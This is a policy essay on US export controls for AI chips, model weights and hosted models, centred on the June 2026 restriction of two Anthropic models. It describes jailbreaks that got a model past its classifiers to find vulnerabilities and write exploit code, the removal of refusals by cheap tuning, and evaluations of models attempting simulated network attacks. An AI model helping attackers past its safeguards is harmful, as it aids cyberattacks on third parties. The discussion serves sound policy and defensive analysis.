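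At a forum, companies could have asked in June 2025 whether the 2023 requirement still applied. A one-page reply might have prevented a year of doubtful shipments, but BIS might not have given one. If departments disagreed about remote access, as WilmerHale suspects, officials could only have told companies that the government had not decided. Even that would have helped, because suppliers could have added a contract clause to cover an unfavorable decision. Some exporters may also have preferred not to ask, because the uncertainty let them keep selling.

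### Should operators help to write the guidance?

Data-centre operators know how customers reserve capacity, how often they exceed it, what data-centre logs record and which sites can actually work as one. BIS needs this information and can't get it from chip companies. Without it, officials could easily repeat the mistake they made with intrusion software in 2013. The need is greater because officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and neither body normally licenses chips. Operators also have to follow the guidance. If it requires a record that no billing system produces, operators will either refuse their suppliers' requests for it, which counts as a red flag, or make up a number.

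The objection is that some operators earn much of their income from the customers the rule is meant to restrict. In the Finnish example, counting average use instead of peak use could decide whether the operator can keep renting 400 chips to the studio. An operator could recommend averages, argue that its sites are separate and ask for a narrow definition of "control". Each suggestion might sound reasonable to an official who has never run a data centre, but together they could leave the rule with little effect. The worry about industry capture is stronger here than with the advisory committees, because a data centre built to serve Chinese companies may have no other business.

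Excluding every operator with covered customers would not leave a neutral group. The remaining members would probably include large American cloud companies, whose overseas data centres are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries. These companies would gain if strict guidance made it harder for local rivals in Malaysia or Brazil to buy chips. The group would also lose the companies with Chinese customers, which know best how those customers arrange their ownership and which questions they try to avoid.

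A reasonable compromise is to let all operators supply facts and test drafts, but to exclude those with substantial income from covered companies from the drafting. Each participant would tell BIS what share of its computing capacity covered companies rent. BIS would write the parts that determine who needs a licence, including how to count capacity and when sites count as linked, and would publish its reasons. Operators could write more of the practical material, such as the standard statement and the list of records, because a mistake there would be easier to notice and would not by itself exempt a customer.

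BIS could also test the draft on real data before adopting it. Ten operators could apply two counting methods to the same month's records and give BIS the results in confidence. If one method put nine operators above the threshold and the other put none, BIS would know how much the choice of method mattered before any company argued for either.

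## Model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which a developer stores as one or more large files. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer. Copying the files costs almost nothing, and nobody can count the copies the way an operator can count the chips in a data centre.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). If each weight takes up four bits, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running it is harder because the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Chip controls therefore limit what a thief could do with stolen weights, although a thief can also rent chips.

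How dangerous a model's weights are depends partly on what people later do with them. Training may give a model the ability to find flaws in software, and someone who has the weights can then tune the model (train it a little further) to strengthen that ability or to stop it refusing harmful requests. Many of a hosted model's safeguards, such as the developer's monitoring of requests and its power to close an account, are not in the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. These safeguards also don't apply to someone running a stolen copy. Two identical files can therefore pose very different risks, which makes weights awkward to describe on a control list.

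### The one list entry for weights

The United States has tried once to describe model weights for export control. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also restricted chips, added weights to the Commerce Control List under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for what a model could do.

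At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100s would take about 14 weeks to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Perkins Coie, that is roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry probably covered no existing model when it appeared.

An exporter needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. Under AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The entry also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US rules.

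The control did not cover open weights, in line with the general principle that published technology is outside the EAR. Oddly, this meant that a developer needed permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them for everyone.

BIS also tried to avoid controlling closed models that were no better than open ones. It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. This exclusion could raise the threshold above 10<sup>26</sup> only if matching the best open models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and apparently it didn't. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an open model, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while xAI used about 86 times as many for its closed Grok 4. The two models have almost the same score on Epoch's capability index. Read literally, the entry would have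 continued to control Grok 4 after anyone could download a model about as capable. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than both but would not have been controlled, because its training took an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch labels its estimates for the two closed models speculative, but even if they are far off, training compute would still seem a poor guide to capability.

A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model qualified for this exclusion. One passage of the rule based the comparison on an "aggregate" of widely used benchmarks and another on an "average", but neither named any benchmarks.

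### Security conditions and the complaint about consultation

A company with its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner could receive controlled weights without a licence, even at a site in most other countries, if the storage facility met certain security conditions. BIS gave facilities until January 2026 to meet them. Among other things, a facility had to:

- meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for commercial cloud services that hold unclassified data, and nine additional controls;
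- have an accredited outside assessor certify its compliance every year;
- use hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering;
- have no windows in the server area;
- keep guards on patrol day and night, or have an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

Other conditions covered AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel. An auditor could check most of the items on this list, and they would make a reasonable first draft of voluntary guidance. But FedRAMP was designed for government data in commercial clouds, whereas dozens of researchers may need to work on a model's weights every day.

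Companies complained that BIS had written the rule without them. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the government had rushed it out before a change of president without meaningful input from industry, and Nvidia said officials had drafted it in secret. The companies were mainly worried about chips. Anthropic, one of the few developers likely to train a model above the threshold for weights, supported the rule overall.

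However, the timetable supports the complaint. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before BIS formally issued it. Companies had to comply from 15 May, the last day for comments, so a developer that reported a flaw that day would already have had to follow the rule as written.

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to enforce it. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, and companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to decide whether the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce would have had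 to send to Congress.

*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that BIS had said it would rescind "portions" of the changes, and that a replacement went to the White House for review in February 2026. A developer could not tell from this whether the entry for weights would survive. BIS rescinded the whole framework, including that entry, in November 2026.

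### What a forum could write about now

No control list entry now specifically covers model weights, but BIS can still restrict them through end-use controls or an "is informed" letter, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A forum on weights would therefore have fewer rules to explain than one on chips. It could still help, because a letter can suddenly make a firm's existing lax practices violations.

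Theft is the easiest subject for a forum, because developers already want to protect their weights, which are their product. Left alone, a firm will still probably spend too little on security, since it pays for the protection while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. In their 2023 commitments to the White House, companies promised to restrict unreleased weights to staff who need them and to watch for insiders who might steal them. A much more detailed 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, lists 38 ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. A forum could build on that report by asking officials which level they expect for which models, and by agreeing on how a firm can show that it has reached that level.

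Firms can help protect model weights by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a 1.4-terabyte model could leave in about 19 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it would take 13 days, which would give the firm a chance to notice. Officials could not choose a sensible limit alone, because they don't know how much ordinary traffic it would block. Answers to users are small, but a research team may move whole copies of a model between clusters.

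**Transfers between a firm's own offices.** If an American developer copies weights to its laboratory in Zurich, the copy is an export even though the firm owns the computers at both ends. Switzerland was not among the 18 partners in the 2025 rule, but the Zurich laboratory could have qualified through its American parent if it met the security conditions. Guidance could recommend that firms log every copy, recording the model version, the receiving legal entity and site, who approved the copy and when it was deleted.

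**Foreign staff.** Giving a foreign engineer access to controlled weights inside the United States can be a deemed export. The 2025 rule waived the licence requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner, whatever their nationality. A visiting doctoral student might not have qualified. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the June 2026 restriction applied to foreign nationals in the United States as well as people abroad. A developer that receives a similar letter may therefore need to find out within hours which of its engineers can open the files.

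A forum could recommend that companies grant access to model weights according to a person's job and vet everyone who has access. This would be legally safer than deciding access by citizenship, because US law restricts citizenship discrimination and the Justice Department has penalised employers that used export rules to justify it.

Developers often compress a model by quantization, storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the model's size by three-quarters and usually reduces its ability only slightly, so it makes sense to treat the smaller version as the same item. The 2025 rule did this for models made abroad.

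Tuning is more difficult. The rule used a limit of 25% in two places but appears to have measured it differently. An approved data centre could tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25% of the original model's training operations. A closed model built on an open one could be subject to control, in Perkins Coie's account, if the added training exceeded 25% of the total or 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whichever was higher. For an original model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the first limit is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If "total" includes the added training, *x*, the second is higher:

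*x* = 0.25 × (2 × 10<sup>26</sup> + *x*), so *x* ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Neither limit is a good measure of danger, because someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of 1% of its original training. A better rule would resemble the one for encryption products, which need a new classification only if the encryption changes. The developer would repeat an agreed set of tests after tuning and treat the tuned model as a new item if a dangerous ability had clearly improved. A forum would have to choose the tests and decide what counts as a clear improvement.

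### Placing weights in a cloud region abroad

Suppose a San Francisco developer wants to run its best closed model in Mumbai, on servers rented from an American cloud company, to give its Indian customers faster answers. Under the 2025 rule, it could have sent the weights without a licence if the data centre met the security conditions. It would probably have needed a licence to send them to an Indian-owned data centre nearby, and BIS would have presumed denial, even if that data centre was more secure.

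The destination alone does not currently create a licence requirement for the weights, but the developer still has to check for prohibited end uses and for any letter that covers the model. BIS's older advice that renting out computing power is not an export concerned what the cloud company provides, so it does not settle whether a developer needs a licence to send its own weights abroad.

The developer encrypts the weights before sending them. BIS does not treat properly encrypted storage abroad as an export if no third party can decrypt it, so a backup copy in Mumbai should not count as one. The working copy is less clear because the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Even if only the developer holds the key, whether it has released anything to the technicians who maintain the cloud company's servers may depend on whether they could read the weights from a server's memory.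 A forum could ask BIS to rule on a few common arrangements.

Cloud systems copy data automatically in case a site fails, so the contract should name the sites where the weights may be stored and require the cloud company to get permission before adding another. The developer could record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, to prove later that two copies are identical. Even slight tuning changes the checksum, so the developer would need to record a new one after every update.

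The November rule covers indirect access, so the cloud operator in Mumbai has to ask who the developer's customers are. Finally, the two firms should agree on how to shut the model down and confirm that every copy is deleted, in case BIS restricts it later.

Most of this would fit on a two-page form. The developer and the cloud company would have to write it together, because the developer knows which versions of the model are dangerous and the cloud company knows where its systems copy data and what its technicians can see.

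### Can a forum matter if anyone can download a rival?

These precautions may seem pointless if a user can legally download a model that is nearly as good. The companies behind the leading open models, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, are Chinese and are unlikely to take advice from an American forum. A forum could also do little about American companies that publish weights, because the export rules do not cover published weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews have so far not covered open models either.

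Kimi K3 is a good test of the objection. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluated the model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

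The evaluators first asked Kimi K3 to develop working attacks that exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. But it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

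In a second test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the most capable finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

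This is bad news for anyone hoping to keep such abilities inside a few companies, though the network had no active defenders and the evaluators gave the model a way in. The results also show a large gap. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. Someone who stole the weights might, so comparing the models without safeguards is the right way to decide whether the weights are worth guarding.

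### A four-month lag and a year of drafting

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, argues that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's four-month estimate could be nearer eight.

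Epoch estimates that open models take four months to match the best closed model, and forums work more slowly than that. Britain and France began consulting on the Pall Mall guidelines for industry in November 2025, and governments adopted them almost exactly a year later. If a forum took as long to agree a text about what the best closed model can do, an open model would have matched that model about eight months before the text appeared. A committee that meets quarterly could draft guidance at one meeting and approve it at the next, but that would leave only a month before an open model caught up. Guidance on weights should therefore not depend on a named model or a fixed level of ability.

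Guidance on how to guard weights stays useful much longer, because a firm can apply the same procedures to each new model. Someone who steals the best closed model on its release day gains about four months over someone who waits for an open equivalent, and stealing it before release gains more time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A secret theft would take that time away from them. The thief could also shorten the lag for everyone by publishing the weights or studying them to improve its own models.

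Guarding a closed model brings less benefit as open models catch up with it. A forum could recommend the strictest protection from late in training until an open model matches the closed one on agreed tests of dangerous abilities, after which the firm could relax its security. Strict security would then cost less, because a firm would apply it to only a few models at a time. This approach would also avoid the mistake in the 2025 rule's exclusion, which compared models by the number of operations used to train them rather than by what they could do.

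If open models fully caught up with closed ones, an attacker would gain little by stealing weights instead of downloading an open model, and the public would have less reason to care how well a firm guards its weights. Securing weights also does not stop a rival from using the hosted model to train an imitation.

Strict guidance can also push customers abroad toward open models, which have no developer watching for misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments that depend on foreign AI to keep open models as a hedge, because the United States showed in June 2026 that access to closed ones can end within days. They also warn that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume. Even so, some customers will switch if security advice makes closed models too difficult to run in places like Mumbai.

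## Dual-use capabilities reached through hosted models

Most users of a closed AI model never have access to its weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return answers. A government worried about what some users will do with the answers can control the model, a person's access to it, or particular outputs, such as design data for a weapon. American export law fits some of these targets better than others. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models and the company switched them off for everyone.

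### The model, the access and the output

Export law fits model weights best, as Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, because a developer that sends a file of weights to a company in Brazil, for example, has sent something out of the country. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect the developer's employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, rather than ordinary users.

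Access to a hosted model is a much weaker fit for the term "release". Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, was a customer for Anthropic's Fable 5. If one of those employees asks the model to summarise a contract, she sees the summary but not the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model stretches the term considerably, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it. BIS's older advisory opinions on cloud services also support this view, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

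Commerce could answer that a user who asks enough questions can train an imitation of the model on its outputs, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

Export law plainly covers some model outputs, but almost nobody can apply it to them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a user in a restricted country who tries to get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The State Department's rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), control technical data based on what it describes, regardless of who or what wrote it, and the EAR treat dual-use technology the same way. The article concludes that the exporter is probably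 the company that deploys the model, since it decides who gets access. The company could still face civil liability if a user tricked the model, because that liability does not depend on fault.

Researchers at the Law Reform Institute, who wrote the article, tested whether this could happen. They worked with an expert on the military rules to put plain questions to publicly available models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapon. The researchers did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not show that the information works. They also did not use jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), so a determined adversary would probably have got more.

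A developer can often say correctly that its model only repeats published information, which the rules do not cover. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something no one has published, and a reply to one user does not publish it. The exclusion for published information is also narrower under the ITAR than under the EAR, so some material on public websites may qualify only under the EAR.

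An expert can take hours to decide whether an answer is controlled, and the decision also depends on who receives the answer. The same answer may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. A model cannot make this judgement while a user waits. Blocking every doubtful subject would make the model much less useful to engineers and students, but the developer risks breaking the law if it blocks none.

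Just Security recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest, taking into account what foreign models already offer. An implementation forum could turn this into practical advice, because the law on outputs already exists and developers lack only a way to follow it. Officials could give developers a short list of subjects on which they expect a model to refuse, and confirm that firms do not have to classify answers on other subjects.

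### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems under a programme called Project Glasswing.

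According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

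Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government, and accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. In Rozenshtein's account, Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

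At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get an individual licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not describe the technical problem.

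Mayer Brown set out the two legal grounds he relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act also allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before, according to an expert Reuters consulted. Both grounds were open to challenge. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Both powers also cover only exports and transfers, so they apply only if access counts as an export or transfer.

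Commerce was worried about outputs that could help hackers. Its letter named two models and in practice stopped access to them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its technical staff then met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech sued to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026).

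On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the less protected model returned first. This order made sense only because Commerce had decided to trust particular users.

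Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's explanation that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

### The safeguard and who tested it

Anthropic's one change in the meantime was to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

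Anthropic also tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. However, Anthropic ran the test itself and had a strong interest in this result.

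CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, did the outside check. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company's account does not give the method, the number of attempts or a pass mark. The finding is also awkward for the government, because it leaves unclear what the safeguards in place on 12 June had failed to do. CAISI may have judged the safeguards as a whole while the officials behind the letter cared about a single hole in them, and without an agreed test, both judgements could be sincere.

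### The account to Congress

Asked about the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Kessler, the BIS under secretary, said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

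Kessler's answer addresses only one of Lutnick's two legal grounds. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before identifying an emerging technology. BIS may send letters without following such a process, but this does not show that it may use the emerging-technology power without following one.

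The hearing also suggested that developers may feel pressure to take part in the government's voluntary reviews. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had invited developers to share models up to 30 days before release but gave officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers may still decline a review, but they know they may then receive a letter.

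### Which users are foreign?

Anthropic's immediate problem was that it could not tell which users the letter covered. A user's address does not settle the question, because a "foreign person" may live in Texas and a citizen living abroad is not a foreign person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many people use a model without logging in to it. For example, a company's sales software may automatically send every employee's requests to the newest version of the model.

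With guidance agreed beforehand, Anthropic could have known what evidence would satisfy BIS. Business customers that need uninterrupted access could certify in advance which employees are US persons and route only those employees' requests to a restricted model. The developer would keep the certificates and a log of which accounts stayed open. On the night of 12 June, Anthropic could then have kept access open for these customers and cut off everyone else.

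A developer could adopt a technology control plan for its own staff, as universities and defence firms already do to keep controlled work from people who aren't authorised to see it. The plan would cover screening, training, logs of internal use and audits. The second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, which resolved the problem of staff access. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on employees might bar the researchers who could fix the flaw, so officials would have done better to include the exemption in the first letter.

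None of this would have kept ordinary subscribers from losing access. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and asking all of them for a passport in case a letter someday imposes a nationality rule would be expensive and intrusive. It would probably be sensible to leave consumers unchecked and accept that such a rule will cut them off.

### How much warning?

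The letter took effect immediately. Reuters reported that the administration contacted Anthropic the same Friday, but it is unclear how long the company had to act before the letter came. The four members asked Commerce how long Anthropic had, and whether Commerce had given it the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

A forum could have agreed on a procedure that depends on how serious the finding is:

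- For a narrow bypass, officials send the developer the prompts and the results, and it has a few days to respond.
- For a serious one, the developer restricts the affected behaviour within hours while both sides investigate.
- If an attack is under way, officials can order an immediate shutdown and give their reasons afterwards.

Anthropic could probably have made Fable 5 refuse nearly all cybersecurity work for a weekend, since it already had classifiers to block requests and an older model to handle the blocked ones. This would have annoyed defenders, but far less than losing the model altogether.

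One argument for giving no warning is that a hostile intelligence service that hears of a coming restriction can use the model as heavily as possible before it takes effect, much as a chip buyer can hurry a shipment. A private warning to the developer avoids most of this risk, provided that the developer acts on it. Officials say that Anthropic would not do so in June, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats one official's claim that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. An agreed procedure would at least have produced a record of who asked for what and when.

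### Lists of trusted users

Commerce took two weeks to approve a list of organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5, although Anthropic had already chosen its Glasswing partners and the June order referred to "trusted partners" for early access. Officials and developers could have agreed on criteria for trusted users before any launch. Such criteria might require a hospital network or an electricity company to name a responsible person, keep the model on managed accounts and report misuse.

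Foreign organisations are the hard cases. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without notice or any contractual remedy. Anthropic said that by 30 June it had restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations and was still working to restore it for other domestic and international partners. Guidance could specify whether a British or Japanese power company can be on the list from the start, and which government vouches for it.

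Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A company that builds its defences around a model would want to know how it might lose its place on the list, so the guidance should also cover removal and appeals. A published standard for admission matters for competition too, because a place is valuable and some of Anthropic's partners are its rivals.

### The test a safeguard must pass

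Anthropic and several other companies have started on the hardest of these questions. Anthropic noted in June that neither developers nor governments had an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. The right-hand column below roughly applies these criteria to Amazon's bypass, using Anthropic's account of the facts.

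| Criterion | A high score means | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts | Low, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Low, though nobody has published the full report |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | Uncertain, since the request was simple but an attack would need more work |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find it online | Low at first, probably higher after the publicity |

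On this scoring, the bypass would hardly have justified a worldwide shutdown. Sacks would presumably have scored capability gain higher, but the framework would have shown that the two sides disagreed about a fact they could test, perhaps in a weekend, by running other models on the same tasks. The June outline did not explain how to combine the scores. A forum would have to settle this, since a little-known jailbreak that adds a great deal of capability is more dangerous than an easy, well-known one that adds none.

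A pass mark also has to account for repeated attempts. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches one half at 69 attempts. An attacker could make that many in minutes with a simple program. This does not mean that Anthropic's new classifier is weak. The company says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and 69 suspicious requests should also alert its monitors. A standard should therefore state how many attempts the tester makes and require tests of the monitoring as well as the filter.

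Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that a rule requiring recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. A forum could therefore count a jailbreak as a failure only if it gives users a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere.

### What agreement could not have settled

Lutnick wrote about diversion to foreign military intelligence, and officials may have had secret information about a particular adversary. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency shared Amazon's concerns. Guidance could not require officials to share such secret information with a group of competing companies. At most, it could name a few people with security clearances at each company who would be allowed to hear it, which would help only if the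 company trusted their summary.

The decision may also have been partly political. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. After the letter, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. This does not show that the security concern was false, and Kessler insisted that BIS had evaluated the risk. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the government had disabled a model it had itself reviewed and cleared, after one company complained. A handbook would not stop officials from punishing a developer, though departing from agreed steps would make their motive easier to see.

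A forum also could not decide whether BIS has authority over access at all. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover access. Anthropic wanted more than guidance. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the letter arrived. Making such testing mandatory would take an act of Congress.

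### What became of the "protocols and standards"

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not elaborate. The letter of 30 June broadened the commitment. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three undertakings: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company did not meet its commitments.

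Anthropic published its own version the same day. It promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic engineers available during the tests. It would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for them to test, and reserve computing power for government research. It also offered to work on a voluntary industry-wide standard.

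In early July, Anthropic followed up on the part it could do without the government by publishing a draft of the severity framework and inviting criticism from governments, academics and other developers. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the draft came with an explanation of how Fable 5 decides whether to allow, monitor or block a cybersecurity request.

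The government's part is harder to trace. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But it released neither the document nor the measures it would use, and gave no starting date (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that this had not changed. Neither the companies nor the government had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI did disclose that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review "productive".

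The commitment led to a public draft from industry and a confidential framework from the government, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two agree. It also falls short of what an implementation forum would produce, because Anthropic accepted the undertakings while its main products were off the market, and breaking them could bring the licence requirement back. Another developer that wanted to avoid the same requirement could read Anthropic's promises but not the standard officials would use to judge its own model.

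### Capability tests as a control criterion

BIS could avoid such letters by putting the dangerous capability on a control list. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish them in a holding category called 0Y521, so that every developer would know the threshold. The 2025 entry for model weights based its threshold on the number of training operations, which turned out to be a poor guide to what a model can do. The alternative is to test the capability itself. A model might need a licence if it can complete a simulated attack on a company network more than a certain share of the time.

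The argument for this has three premises:

- A test can measure a dangerous ability reliably enough to decide who needs a licence.
- The result stays true of the product that customers use.
- Officials and competitors can trust whoever runs the test.

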